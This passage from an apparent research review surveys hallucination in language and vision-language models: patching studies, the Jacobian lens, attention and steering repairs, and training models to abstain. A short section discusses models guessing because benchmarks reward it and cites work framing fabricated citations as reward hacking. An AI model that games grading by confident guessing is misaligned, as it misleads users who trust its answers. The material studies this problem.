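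*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) sets out a better experimental design for text models. It copies states from a correct run into a wrong run of the same prompt, and vice versa. As controls, it copies states from a correct run of a different prompt and from another wrong run of the same prompt. It also measures how often rerunning the prompt gives the right answer. With these comparisons, a researcher could tell whether a correction needed the right state or whether any disturbance would have worked.

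Even then, the correct run might supply information that the wrong run lacked. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) avoids this by taking states from the failed run. In two text models, at least one such patch recovered the right answer for almost every problem, including those the model had got wrong. When random vectors of the same size replaced the states behind the successful patches, only 20.7 percent of those patches still worked. With many patches tried per problem, some would probably work by luck, but the low success rate of random vectors suggests that luck isn't the main explanation.

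A similar test on blue bananas would use only states from the run that ended in "yellow". Venhoff and colleagues did something like this for factual questions. They sent visual tokens through a VLM's early layers a second time, which fixed only a small share of the errors.

### When the picture overrides stored knowledge

The opposite conflict is also common. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma3-12B pictures of odd scenes, each with a sentence to complete. For a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, the sentence was "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78 percent without the picture and 17 percent with it, while "sun" rose to 26 percent. Across 436 pictures, LLaVA-NeXT rated the commonsense word above the one matching the picture only 27 percent of the time.

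"Sun" describes the picture correctly, so it is not really an error. The experiment is useful because it shows which parts of the model affect the balance between commonsense and the picture. Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to each attention head and picked the 20 that most favoured the commonsense word and the 20 that most favoured the picture. The heads that favoured the picture gave 61 percent of their attention to the image, compared with 29 percent for those that favoured the commonsense word.

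They then changed the attention from the last token:

attention to the image in picture-favouring heads × (1 − λ)

attention to the text in knowledge-favouring heads × (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.5, for example, a picture-favouring head that gave the image 0.6 of its attention would give it 0.3. In LLaVA-NeXT, positive values of λ raised the share of commonsense answers to 74 percent, and negative values lowered it to 16 percent. In Gemma3, positive values raised it from 18 to 83 percent. Changing 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect. Reducing the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image left accuracy unchanged on ordinary questions about which objects were present, so these heads seem to matter mainly when picture and knowledge conflict.

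The intervention shifted LLaVA-NeXT's balance by 47 points towards stored knowledge but by only 11 towards the picture. A shift towards the picture would help with a blue banana, though there was less room for one because the model already followed the picture 73 percent of the time.

Lietzow and colleagues compared the two conflicts directly with 469 recoloured pictures. For example, they showed models a blue strawberry and asked either what colour it was in the picture or what colour strawberries usually are. Recolouring lowered accuracy on the first question by at most 7.3 points. Accuracy on the second fell from above 90 percent with ordinary pictures to between 18 and 56 percent with recoloured ones. High accuracy with ordinary pictures doesn't prove that the models knew the usual colours, because those colours were visible, but a VLM very probably has the usual colour of strawberries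 stored. Most of the errors with recoloured pictures therefore look like recall failures caused by the picture.

In the patching tests, between 2.5 and 4.8 percent of attention heads stood out. Some of these promoted the answer from the run that supplied the patch. Switching those heads off changed 68 to 96 percent of correct answers about the usual colour, but at most 7.5 percent of correct answers about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that VLMs follow the picture by default and need these heads to override it. Part of the difference arises because they found the heads by comparing the two questions. When they found heads by comparing two pictures instead, switching them off changed up to 41 percent of answers about the picture.

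The analysis covered only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. As with the bananas, the test shows what the correct answers depend on, but not what happens inside a model that answers "blue" when asked about strawberries in general. It also suggests that a repair that always favours the picture would make this second kind of error worse.

### Edited optical illusions

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. A VLM that has learned about the illusion from text can say the circles are equal without comparing them. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) tested this by editing 27 classic illusions so that the usual answer became wrong, for example by making one circle larger. It also included control versions without the misleading surroundings. A model had to answer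 two opposite questions correctly, such as whether the circles were the same and whether they were different.

| Model | Classic illusion (%) | Edited illusion (%) | Classic control (%) | Edited control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Claude-Opus-4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 |

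Sun and colleagues divide the change in accuracy on the illusions by the change on the controls. The ratio is 87.3 / 44.3 = 1.97 for GPT-5, which they interpret as memory overriding vision. It is 1.01 for Claude-Opus-4.1, which they interpret as competition between memory and vision, and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose errors they attribute mainly to poor vision.

GPT-5 also has trouble seeing the edits. In the controls, it missed almost half of them even without the illusion, so memory can explain at most the further drop from 52 to 4.5 percent. That drop is still large, and the language prior that helps on a famous picture evidently hurts when someone edits the picture.

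Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its accuracy on edited size illusions by 64 points but lowered its accuracy on the classic versions by 84. Sun and colleagues take the gain as a sign that GPT-5 can see the difference once it stops relying on memory. But a model that compared the sizes properly would do well on both versions, so the instruction may just have changed GPT-5's usual answer from "same" to "different".

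### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens relies on middle layers arranging information the same way as the last layer. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the output step uses the first to score "dog" and the second to score "cat". If later layers usually move the first number into the second place, a middle-layer state of (3, 0) will lead the model towards "cat", but the logit lens will decode it as "dog".

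The Jacobian lens corrects for such changes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's technical paper on the method, measures how a tiny change to a middle-layer state h changes the last-layer states at the same token and later ones. Averaging these effects over many tokens and 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for each layer. The lens then computes

word scores = W × norm(Jh)

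where W is the model's output step and "norm" is the rescaling that comes before it. In the example, J would turn (3, 0) into (0, 3), which gives the reading "cat". If J left h unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Because of the averaging, the lens finds words that a state generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. It works only for words that are a single token.

To check that Claude uses what the lens finds, Anthropic edited the hidden states. In one test, Claude had silently chosen a sport and the lens showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude named rugby. In another test, Claude had read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked.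 Because information can affect one task and not another, a patching result for one question about a picture may not hold for a different question about it.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) adapts the lens to VLMs. It averages separately over image, text and formatting tokens so that each kind counts equally, and adds a second lens that traces effects from the vision encoder through the whole language model.

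### A lamp that is not there

*Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a forum post from July 2026, applies the Jacobian lens to LLaVA-1.5-7B. When asked whether there was a lamp in each of 39 photographs without one, LLaVA said "yes" every time, as it also did when a lamp was present.

At the visual tokens, however, the lens gave the names of objects in the photographs a median rank of 16 among 32,000 vocabulary tokens. An absent lamp ranked 111th when the question mentioned it, and absent objects that the question did not mention ranked 430th. The ordinary logit lens also separated present objects from absent ones, so the finding does not depend on the new method.

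The author then asked LLaVA to choose between options, such as whether the picture showed a lamp or a dog. LLaVA chose correctly in 77 of 78 trials, counting "Dalmatian" as a dog. The author concludes that the model had the evidence all along, but its bias towards "yes" overrode it.

The choice is easier, however, because one of the options is the object in the image. LLaVA can answer "dog" by recognising the dog, without detecting that there is no lamp. The yes-or-no question requires it to treat a weak signal for "lamp" as a reason to say "no", and it may never have learned to do that. Offering two absent objects along with "neither" would test more fairly whether it can report an absence.

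Swapping the directions for "dog" and "cat" in the prompt and visual tokens made LLaVA describe a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots. Swapping the directions for two unrelated words at the same strength had no effect. This is some evidence that LLaVA uses the information in these directions when it describes a picture, but the post doesn't test the same edit on the yes-or-no question. On that question, LLaVA's leaning towards "yes" built up through the layers in almost the same way whether the object was present or absent, which suggests that the answer hardly depended on the picture. The experiment covers one model and 13 kinds of object. An easy extension would be to strengthen or remove the "lamp" direction at the visual tokens and measure how far the scores for "yes" and "no" move, even if the answer stays the same.

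## Repairs tested on wrong answers about images

A repair can test a diagnosis as well as improve a model. If a VLM calls a red lamp green because it attended to a green shop sign, directing its attention to the lamp should help more than a sharper picture, but if the encoder lost the lamp's color, the sharper picture should help more. A convincing test would try both repairs on both kinds of error. It would also avoid repairs that supply the answer, because a VLM may well repeat "red" if the prompt contains it, whatever caused the original error.

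### Directing attention to the object

Veikherman and colleagues tested an attention boost on errors about an object's colour, material and shape. In every layer and attention head, they added a constant α to the raw attention scores that text tokens give to the visual tokens inside the object's bounding box. This multiplies the weight of those tokens, relative to all others, by e^α. With α = 2, the factor is about 7.4, so a lamp that received 5 percent of the attention would receive 28 percent.

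The boost corrected 25.2 percent of the errors in which the probes had found evidence for the right answer, and 12 percent of the other errors. The test is clean in one respect, because the boost leaves the visual tokens unchanged and affects only the information that passes from them to the text tokens.

The difference between the groups fits the diagnosis, but the 12 percent of "no evidence" errors that the boost fixed still need explaining. If the boost could fix only reporting failures, and fixed them equally often in both groups, up to 48 percent of the "no evidence" errors would be reporting failures that the probes had missed. Some of the fixes could also be luck, because questions about shape have only five options, so a wrong answer that changes at random becomes right one time in four. The study does not compare boosting attention to the object with another repair, such as boosting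 attention to a random part of the picture.

Three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence stayed wrong, for several likely reasons. The object probe relies on attention to the object, so the model was probably already attending to it in these cases. More attention would not help if the attention heads copy "lamp" but not "red", or if the language prior still outweighs the colour. Some of the detected evidence may be false. The labels also require the model to call an octagonal stop sign "triangular", which no boost should make it do.

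The researchers also limited the strength of the boost to α = 2, because a larger α corrects more errors but also spoils more right answers. The boost spoiled 3.3 percent of right answers at α = 1, 4.7 percent at 2 and 10 percent at 3. LLaVA got 39.2 percent of the questions wrong, so if the reported rates apply to it, the boost would fix about 91 of 392 errors in 1,000 questions and spoil about 29 right answers, a net gain of about 6 percentage points. The boost also requires someone to mark the object first, so Veikherman and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept.

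### Steering towards the picture

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried steering to correct errors such as a VLM calling the blue banana yellow. They used 200 examples to find the average difference between a model's hidden states for recoloured pictures and for the originals. They then multiplied this difference by a chosen strength and added it to the hidden state at every token while the model answered questions about 293 other recoloured pictures.

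A second version used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. This version strengthened 50 features that were more active for recoloured pictures and weakened 50 that were more active for the originals. The table gives each method's results at its best layer.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Method | Layer | Gain (points) | Answers improved | Answers worsened |
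|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.0 | Average difference | 12 | 1.4 | 6 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.0 | Autoencoder | 4 | 2.0 | 6 | 0 |
| InternVL2 | 83.6 | Average difference | 3 | 3.4 | 16 | 6 |
| InternVL2 | 83.6 | Autoencoder | 3 | 3.8 | 14 | 3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 88.4 | Average difference | 6 | 3.4 | 11 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 88.4 | Autoencoder | 3 | 2.0 | 8 | 2 |

The most successful of these repairs fixed only about a third of a model's errors (16 of roughly 48 for InternVL2). LLaVA's result, with six answers improved and two worsened, could easily be luck. The researchers also appear to have chosen the layer and strength on the same 293 pictures they tested on. For the average difference, one of the strengths they tried was zero, which changes nothing, so the best setting could hardly have shown a loss.

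One advantage of the design is that the direction is an average over many colours, so it contains little about blue in particular. A model that switches to "blue" therefore probably got the colour from the picture. By contrast, when El-Shangiti and colleagues steered counts, they used the true count to choose the direction.

Steering may still work by making the model less likely to answer with an object's usual colour. That would help on this test, where every picture is recoloured, but could cause errors on pictures of ordinary yellow bananas, which the trial did not include. The trial also did not compare the steering direction with a random one.

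Steering worked best in early layers. In InternVL2, the average difference gained 3.4 points at layer 3, 2.4 at layers 6 and 13, and almost nothing at layers 19 and 26. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues explain that steering must come before the model resolves the conflict between the picture and the prior. An early change can affect every later step that copies colour to the answer, but by the late layers much of that copying is done. This is probably not the whole explanation, because replacing the visual tokens near the point where the picture's colour overtakes the prior still flipped about half of InternVL2's answers. An average direction may also suit individual pictures less well in later layers, where the hidden states for different pictures are further apart.

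### Keeping a description tied to the picture

Long descriptions have a related problem, because each new word depends partly on the words before it and the model can drift away from the picture. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, save the last-layer hidden state of the prompt's last token, c, before the model writes anything. They then mix it into a middle layer as the model writes each word:

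new state = (1 − α) × current state + α × c

In the simple version, α is fixed. The dynamic version uses the logit lens to find words at risk. Fazli and colleagues found that the probability of the model's final candidates rises in earlier layers for real objects than for invented ones. They therefore measure M, the probability that the layers give on average to the words the last layer ranks highest, and set

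α = α_max × cos(π/2 × M/β)

with α = 0 once M exceeds β. For the model InstructBLIP, α_max is 0.4 and β is 0.7. A word with M = 0.11 gets an α of about 0.39, and one with M = 0.6 gets only 0.09.

They had three VLMs describe 500 photographs and counted the descriptions that mentioned at least one object that wasn't there.

| Model | No repair (%) | Fixed α (%) | Dynamic α (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 55.2 | 35.2 | 34.0 |
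| InstructBLIP | 55.6 | 32.4 | 32.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 33.0 | 26.0 | 26.4 |

The dynamic version is hardly better than the fixed version on this test, and it runs the model twice for every token. The fixed version needs only one extra run per picture.

A method can also avoid inventing objects by mentioning fewer of them. On another test, the dynamic version cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions containing any hallucination from 48.1 to 25.0 percent, while the share of real objects mentioned fell only from 50.4 to 48.1 percent, so mentioning fewer objects can explain only a small part of the improvement.

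The saved state comes from the same picture and prompt, so it adds nothing the model hadn't already computed. This suggests that the model had useful information at the start and failed to use it later. But the repair prevents false statements rather than recovering right answers, and so does TruthPrInt, which backtracks when a detector flags an object word. In one example, it replaced "There" with "The" at the start of a sentence that would have described something not in the picture. Mixing in the saved state from a different picture would show how much of the effect depends on visual information.

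### Highlighting part of the picture

Liu and colleagues changed the picture itself. They used about 100 pictures with marked evidence to find the layers whose attention best matched the marks. For each new question, they averaged the attention of those layers, removed isolated bright spots and smoothed the result into a mask with values e between 0 and 1. They then multiplied the brightness of each pixel by

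0.5 + 0.5e

The regions with the most attention keep their brightness, and those with the least are dimmed to half brightness. The model then answers the question from the edited picture.

They tested this on eight VLMs with questions about text in documents, receipts and photographs. The share of answers that matched the reference exactly rose by 3.6 to 11.1 points. Telling the models in words to attend to the evidence changed this share by less than a point in either direction. An earlier masking method, which was worse at locating the evidence, gained only 0.9 to 4.2 points, so it probably matters which region is highlighted.

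Liu and colleagues take the improvement as support for their view that VLMs see the evidence but fail to use it. For four of the eight models, however, they had technical trouble extracting attention and used masks from Qwen2.5-VL instead. One of these four, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, had the largest gain, which shows that it benefited from masks based on another model's attention. The models that used attention from their own family gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

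With 30 percent of the image patches masked, highlighting also raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score on one set of questions by 25.8 points, more than tripling it. Highlighting helped more when some of the evidence was gone, which is unexpected for a repair meant to make the model use evidence it had ignored. Darkening the background may have made the remaining text easier to encode.

Errors are generally hard to diagnose by highlighting or cropping because the vision encoder mixes information between patches. Darkening the sky in a photo, for example, also changes the vector for a lamp. This may be why Veikherman and colleagues detected evidence slightly more often after blurring the surroundings, even though the object's pixels hadn't changed.

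Cropping changes the encoding even more. In Gemma 3, each visual token covers a 56-by-56-pixel square, so a lamp 14 pixels wide and high fills a sixteenth of one square. If a researcher crops the picture to a quarter of its width and height around the lamp and enlarges the crop to full size, the lamp fills an area as large as the whole square. A right answer after cropping could mean that the model had already encoded the red but attended to other parts of the image, or that it encoded the red only after the crop. To tell which, a researcher could probe the original visual tokens for red and check whether cropping helps mainly when the probe doesn't find it.

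### Asking again after a likely miscount

El-Shangiti and colleagues used a probe to decide when a VLM should count again. If the probe put the chance of a wrong answer at 50 percent or more, they gave the model the picture and question again, along with its old answer and the text "That's definitely wrong. The correct count should be:".

Asking again about the pictures the probe selected raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average, and by up to 15.6, across four models and four sets of artificial pictures. Asking again about every picture raised it by 3.4 points on average, and asking about the same number of randomly chosen pictures raised it by 1.9, so the probe helps to choose the right cases. In the case with the 15.6-point gain, choosing pictures at random gained 11.1 points. On real photographs, asking again about every picture gained 6.9 points on average, slightly more than the 6.4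 gained with the probe.

The new prompt also rules out one of the nine possible counts, so a blind guess among the other eight would be right one time in eight. InternVL2-1B got 74 percent of the artificial pictures wrong, so blind guessing with a perfect error detector would add about 9 points to its accuracy. It gained only 7.3 points, even though its detectors were nearly perfect, which gives no reason to think that it retrieved a count it had encoded.

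Qwen3-VL-8B is a better case because it gained 4.8 points, while guessing would have added only about 2.2. The model may have reported a count it had already encoded, or counted more accurately the second time.

The claim that the answer is "definitely wrong" is false when the probe flags a correct count. In those cases, the models kept their answer 72 to 95 percent of the time on average, depending on the set of artificial pictures. A gentler prompt that began a careful recount produced larger gains on three of the four sets, but the models abandoned more correct answers.

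### Choosing a repair for each error

Vo and colleagues came closest to treating each diagnosis differently. Their probes predict where a question falls in the attribution tree, and GPT-5 then carries out the matching repair:

- **Degraded image:** GPT-5 generates a clearer version of the picture.
- **Unknown entity:** GPT-5 identifies the subject and describes it in one or two sentences.
- **Unrecallable fact:** the VLM names the subject, and GPT-5 puts that name into the question.
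- **Unknown fact:** the VLM names the subject, and GPT-5 supplies one to three facts relevant to the question.

The VLM then answers again. If the probes predict success, it keeps its first answer. Accuracy on questions about plants and animals rose from 5–12 percent to 40–47 percent, depending on the model. On PopVQA it rose from 22–32 percent to 55–64 percent. The gains were 30.8 to 39.3 points, far larger than those of any other repair here.

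Much of this improvement probably comes from what GPT-5 knows. The repair for unknown facts usually contributed the most, and it supplies a relevant fact that can be the answer itself, as when the question is where the pale tussock moth is native to. A short description of an unknown entity can also contain the answer. For example, a sentence about Mukden Palace might well mention China. Only the repair for unrecallable facts adds no outside facts about the subject. It closely resembles asking the VLM to name the entity first, which doesn't require GPT-5.

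Vo and colleagues do not report testing repairs chosen at random or a single repair used for every question. Supplying facts every time might work just as well, because a fact in the prompt helps whether the model never stored it or failed to recall it. The gains therefore show that GPT-5's help works, but not how much the diagnosis contributed. The probes often predict the wrong branch, so many questions must have received a mismatched repair. Comparing their results with those of correctly routed questions would give a first estimate of the diagnosis's contribution without new experiments.

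### When the evidence is missing

These studies test remedies for missing evidence less directly. Vo and colleagues tested one, image repair, but on pictures they had damaged themselves. GPT-5 may also recognise the moth in a blurred picture and redraw its markings from what it has learned about moths, in which case the new picture would contain evidence that the old one lacked.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that higher resolution wouldn't help with the blue banana, because the models already encode the colour and the problem comes later. They did not test this, although raising the resolution would have been a suitable mismatched repair. Even when the problem is in perception, higher resolution isn't always the right remedy, since the VLMs in *SemVink* recognised hidden figures only after the researchers shrank the pictures.

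The fairest comparison of repairs is still Fu and colleagues' experiment, in which fine-tuning the language model usually helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector. But their tasks mostly involved points and objects that the encoder could already represent, so the results may differ for details it might miss, such as a traffic light a few pixels wide.

### Repairs and their costs

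| Diagnosis | Matching repair | Measured gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model encodes the attribute but takes too little from the object | Boost attention to the object | Corrects 25.2% of errors with detected evidence and 12% of others | Someone must mark the object; 4.7% of right answers become wrong |
| The usual colour outweighs the colour in the picture | Steer hidden states in early layers | 1.4 to 3.8 points | 200 example pictures; up to 6 of 293 answers get worse |
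| A long description drifts away from the picture | Mix in the hidden state from before the first word | 6.6 to 23.4 points fewer descriptions with an invented object (dynamic version) | Two runs per token, or one extra run per picture for the fixed version |
| The model attends to the evidence but doesn't use it | Darken the rest of the picture | 3.6 to 11.1 points | About 100 marked pictures to choose layers; an extra run per question |
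| The model encodes the right count but reports another | Ask again when a probe predicts an error | 0.5 to 15.6 points | Labelled pictures to train the probe; a second run for flagged answers |
| The cause varies between questions | Choose among four repairs | 30.8 to 39.3 points | Trained probes, calls to GPT-5 and a second run |
| The picture is too degraded | Generate a clearer picture | Included in the row above | Image generation, which may invent details |

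## Repairs tested on wrong factual answers

If a model gets a fact wrong because it never stored it, the right answer has to come from outside the model. It usually comes from retrieval, where a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval on two small models with four sets of factual questions. With retrieval, right answers rose from 22.7 to 38.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 32.1 to 37.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61.4 to 46.5 percent, but Llama's rose slightly, from 53.1 to 54.1 percent, so Llama's gain in right answers came from refusing less often. Wei and colleagues note that retrieved documents can mislead a model when they are irrelevant or false.

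### Teaching a model new facts

Early evidence suggested that further training could do harm, although it seems like a more lasting repair. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and sampled 16 answers each time. They called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. The test used only the model's answers, so the model may have known some of these facts but failed to recall them.

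They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The table compares two of the training sets. "Early" means they stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, and "late" means they stopped after 50 passes through the data.

| Facts in the training set | Accuracy on all test questions, early (%) | Late (%) | Accuracy on facts the model always got right before, early (%) | Late (%) |
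|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes answered correctly before | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After long training on unknown facts, the model failed on almost half of the test questions that it had previously always answered correctly. The results don't show whether the training erased these facts or made them harder to recall.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, which explains why stopping early avoided most of the damage. A simple formula fitted the results well:

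accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of training set that was known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that was unknown and learned)

When the model already knows half the facts in its training set, stopping once it has learned only the examples of known facts gives 40.6 percent accuracy, compared with 36.4 percent if training continues until it has learned them all. Removing the unknown facts also prevented most of the drop in accuracy late in training.

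Later researchers looked for the mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings from other researchers: fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers that training had paired with unknown facts, and learning a new fact made the words of its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. The 2025 study itself separates the types of knowledge and task that earlier experiments had mixed.

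If models imitate the answers that training pairs with unknown facts, one could pair those facts with "I don't know" instead.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, ask why models don't already say "I don't know" more often, and begin their answer with pretraining. A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so it must have seen the date. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such arbitrary facts will be at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of birthdays. The bound matters little for national capitals, which appear many times in training text.

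The second part concerns grading. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score even when p is 1/365, as with the birthday in OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give it less credit than a fair answer with factual errors.

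They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint misprints this as 2.) The expected score for answering is then

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

| Chance of being right | Score for answering | Score for "I don't know" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 | 0 | Answer |
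| 75% | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 60% | −0.6 | 0 | Refuse |
| 20% | −2.2 | 0 | Refuse |

The rule can reverse the ranking of real models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and refused the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with a three-point penalty for each wrong answer it would score −210 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −46. Both scores are below the zero a model would get by refusing every question.

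When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to guess if unsure, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100, getting roughly 6 right and 56 wrong. Most of its refusals had therefore been on questions it would have got wrong.

They also tested whether models adjust when told how they will be scored. They told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that refusing would earn 75 percent of the credit for a right answer, which creates the same incentive as the three-point penalty. The models refused more often, but all four still scored below zero on the penalty scale.

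The last safeguard tested has a model answer twice and refuse if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points. When the prompt set a confidence threshold of 50 percent, equivalent to a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised all four models' scores.

### Objections to the grading argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a language model can't choose between guessing and withholding an answer, because its architecture always produces another token, and that incentives therefore change only the style of what it writes. But "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and GPT-5-mini wrote something like it for 63 percent of the questions. The objection is stronger against the idea that a model consults an inner estimate of its confidence before it answers, though the grading argument doesn't depend on that idea.

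*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises the better objection that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes of hallucination but do not separate the two by experiment. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest reply differs.

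The test of the safeguard also shows only which procedure scores higher. It doesn't show that developers would train more cautious models if popular benchmarks changed their scoring. Kalai and colleagues accept that real users rarely state a threshold.

### Training models to refuse

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of the reward more directly. They used reinforcement learning, sampling a group of answers to each question and making those with above-average rewards more likely. One version gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including a refusal. The other, TruthRL, used the same rewards except that a refusal got 0.

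Suppose a group contains one refusal and three wrong answers. Under the first reward, all four get −1, so the model learns nothing from the refusal. Under TruthRL, the average is −0.75, so the refusal scores above average and becomes more likely. With two right answers, one refusal and one wrong answer, the average is 0.25 and the refusal becomes less likely. In general, TruthRL makes refusals more likely when a group has more wrong answers than right ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50 percent.

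For comparison, they also used R-Tuning, which fine-tunes each model to write "I don't know" for questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. The table gives averages over the four question sets, without retrieval.

| Training | Llama: right (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) | Qwen: right (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
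| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

The right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated refusals and increased errors in both models, as the grading argument predicts. Since the two rewards differ only in how they treat refusals, this result is stronger evidence for the argument than the benchmark scores are.

TruthRL cut Llama's errors by 32.6 points and raised its refusals by 33.7 points, with almost no loss of correct answers. Qwen's correct answers fell by 4.1 points, a loss of nearly a fifth. With retrieval, TruthRL also raised Llama's share of correct answers from 37.7 to 44.4 percent, so the training did more than replace errors with refusals.

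The trained models would still do badly under a stricter rule. Llama was right in about 60 percent of the answers it gave, which meets a threshold of 50 percent but not one of 75 percent.

A fixed reward for refusing can also stall training. According to *KARL* (2026), a model that refuses too much early in training may never recover, because once every answer in a group is a refusal, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, varies the reward for refusing by question. It estimates the model's chance of answering correctly and sets the basic reward for refusing to 1 minus that chance. The basic reward is therefore 0.1 for a question the model would get right 90 percent of the time and 0.95 for one it would get right 5 percent of the time.

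*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards a model during training for answers that pass a check against retrieved documents. Qwen3-8B trained this way refused to answer 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a dataset about entities of varying popularity, and lost less than 15 percent of its previous accuracy.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state its confidence instead of refusing. They add a Brier score to the reward, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). For a confidence of 0.8, the penalty is 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Because the model doesn't refuse, the answer stays available to a user who is willing to check it.

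### Steering towards true answers

Refusing to answer cannot recover a fact the model has stored. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to recover such facts by steering. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether scholars once believed the Earth was flat. These questions suit the method because a model has probably read both the myth and the correction.

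Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B to separate true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3 percent of the time. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, for each new token, changed each head's output to

original output + ασθ

Here θ is the difference-of-means direction for true and false answers, σ is how much outputs typically vary along that direction, and α is the chosen strength, usually 15.

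The main score combines how often answers are true with how often they are informative, so a model can't score well by always writing "I have no comment". Steering raised this score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and from 51.5 to 74.0 percent in Vicuna, a similar model.

Other results from the same study are less impressive. When the models chose between given answers, steering improved Alpaca by only 4 points and Vicuna by 6. Plain LLaMA-7B scored 43.5 percent with steering, 49.5 with a few worked examples in the prompt, and 51.4 with both. Steering with directions learned from TruthfulQA raised accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points on three other question sets. The study also cites a 40-point gap between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's own answers, but the probe only had to choose between true and false, while the model had to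 write an answer.

Later results give little reason to expect more from steering on ordinary factual questions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, steering along truth directions hardly changed the model's preference for right answers. A fixed vector can push a model from a myth towards a correction the model already associates with the question, but it can't specify which of several record labels signed a band.

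### Training on the verdict of a probe

A probe can also guide training instead of changing hidden states directly. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards*, using Gemma-3-12B and questions that call for long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro first used web search to label the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. They trained one probe to find claims and another to detect whether those claims were hallucinated.

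When the second probe flags a claim, the system asks Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores form the main part of the reward. Using probes this way cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every attempt.

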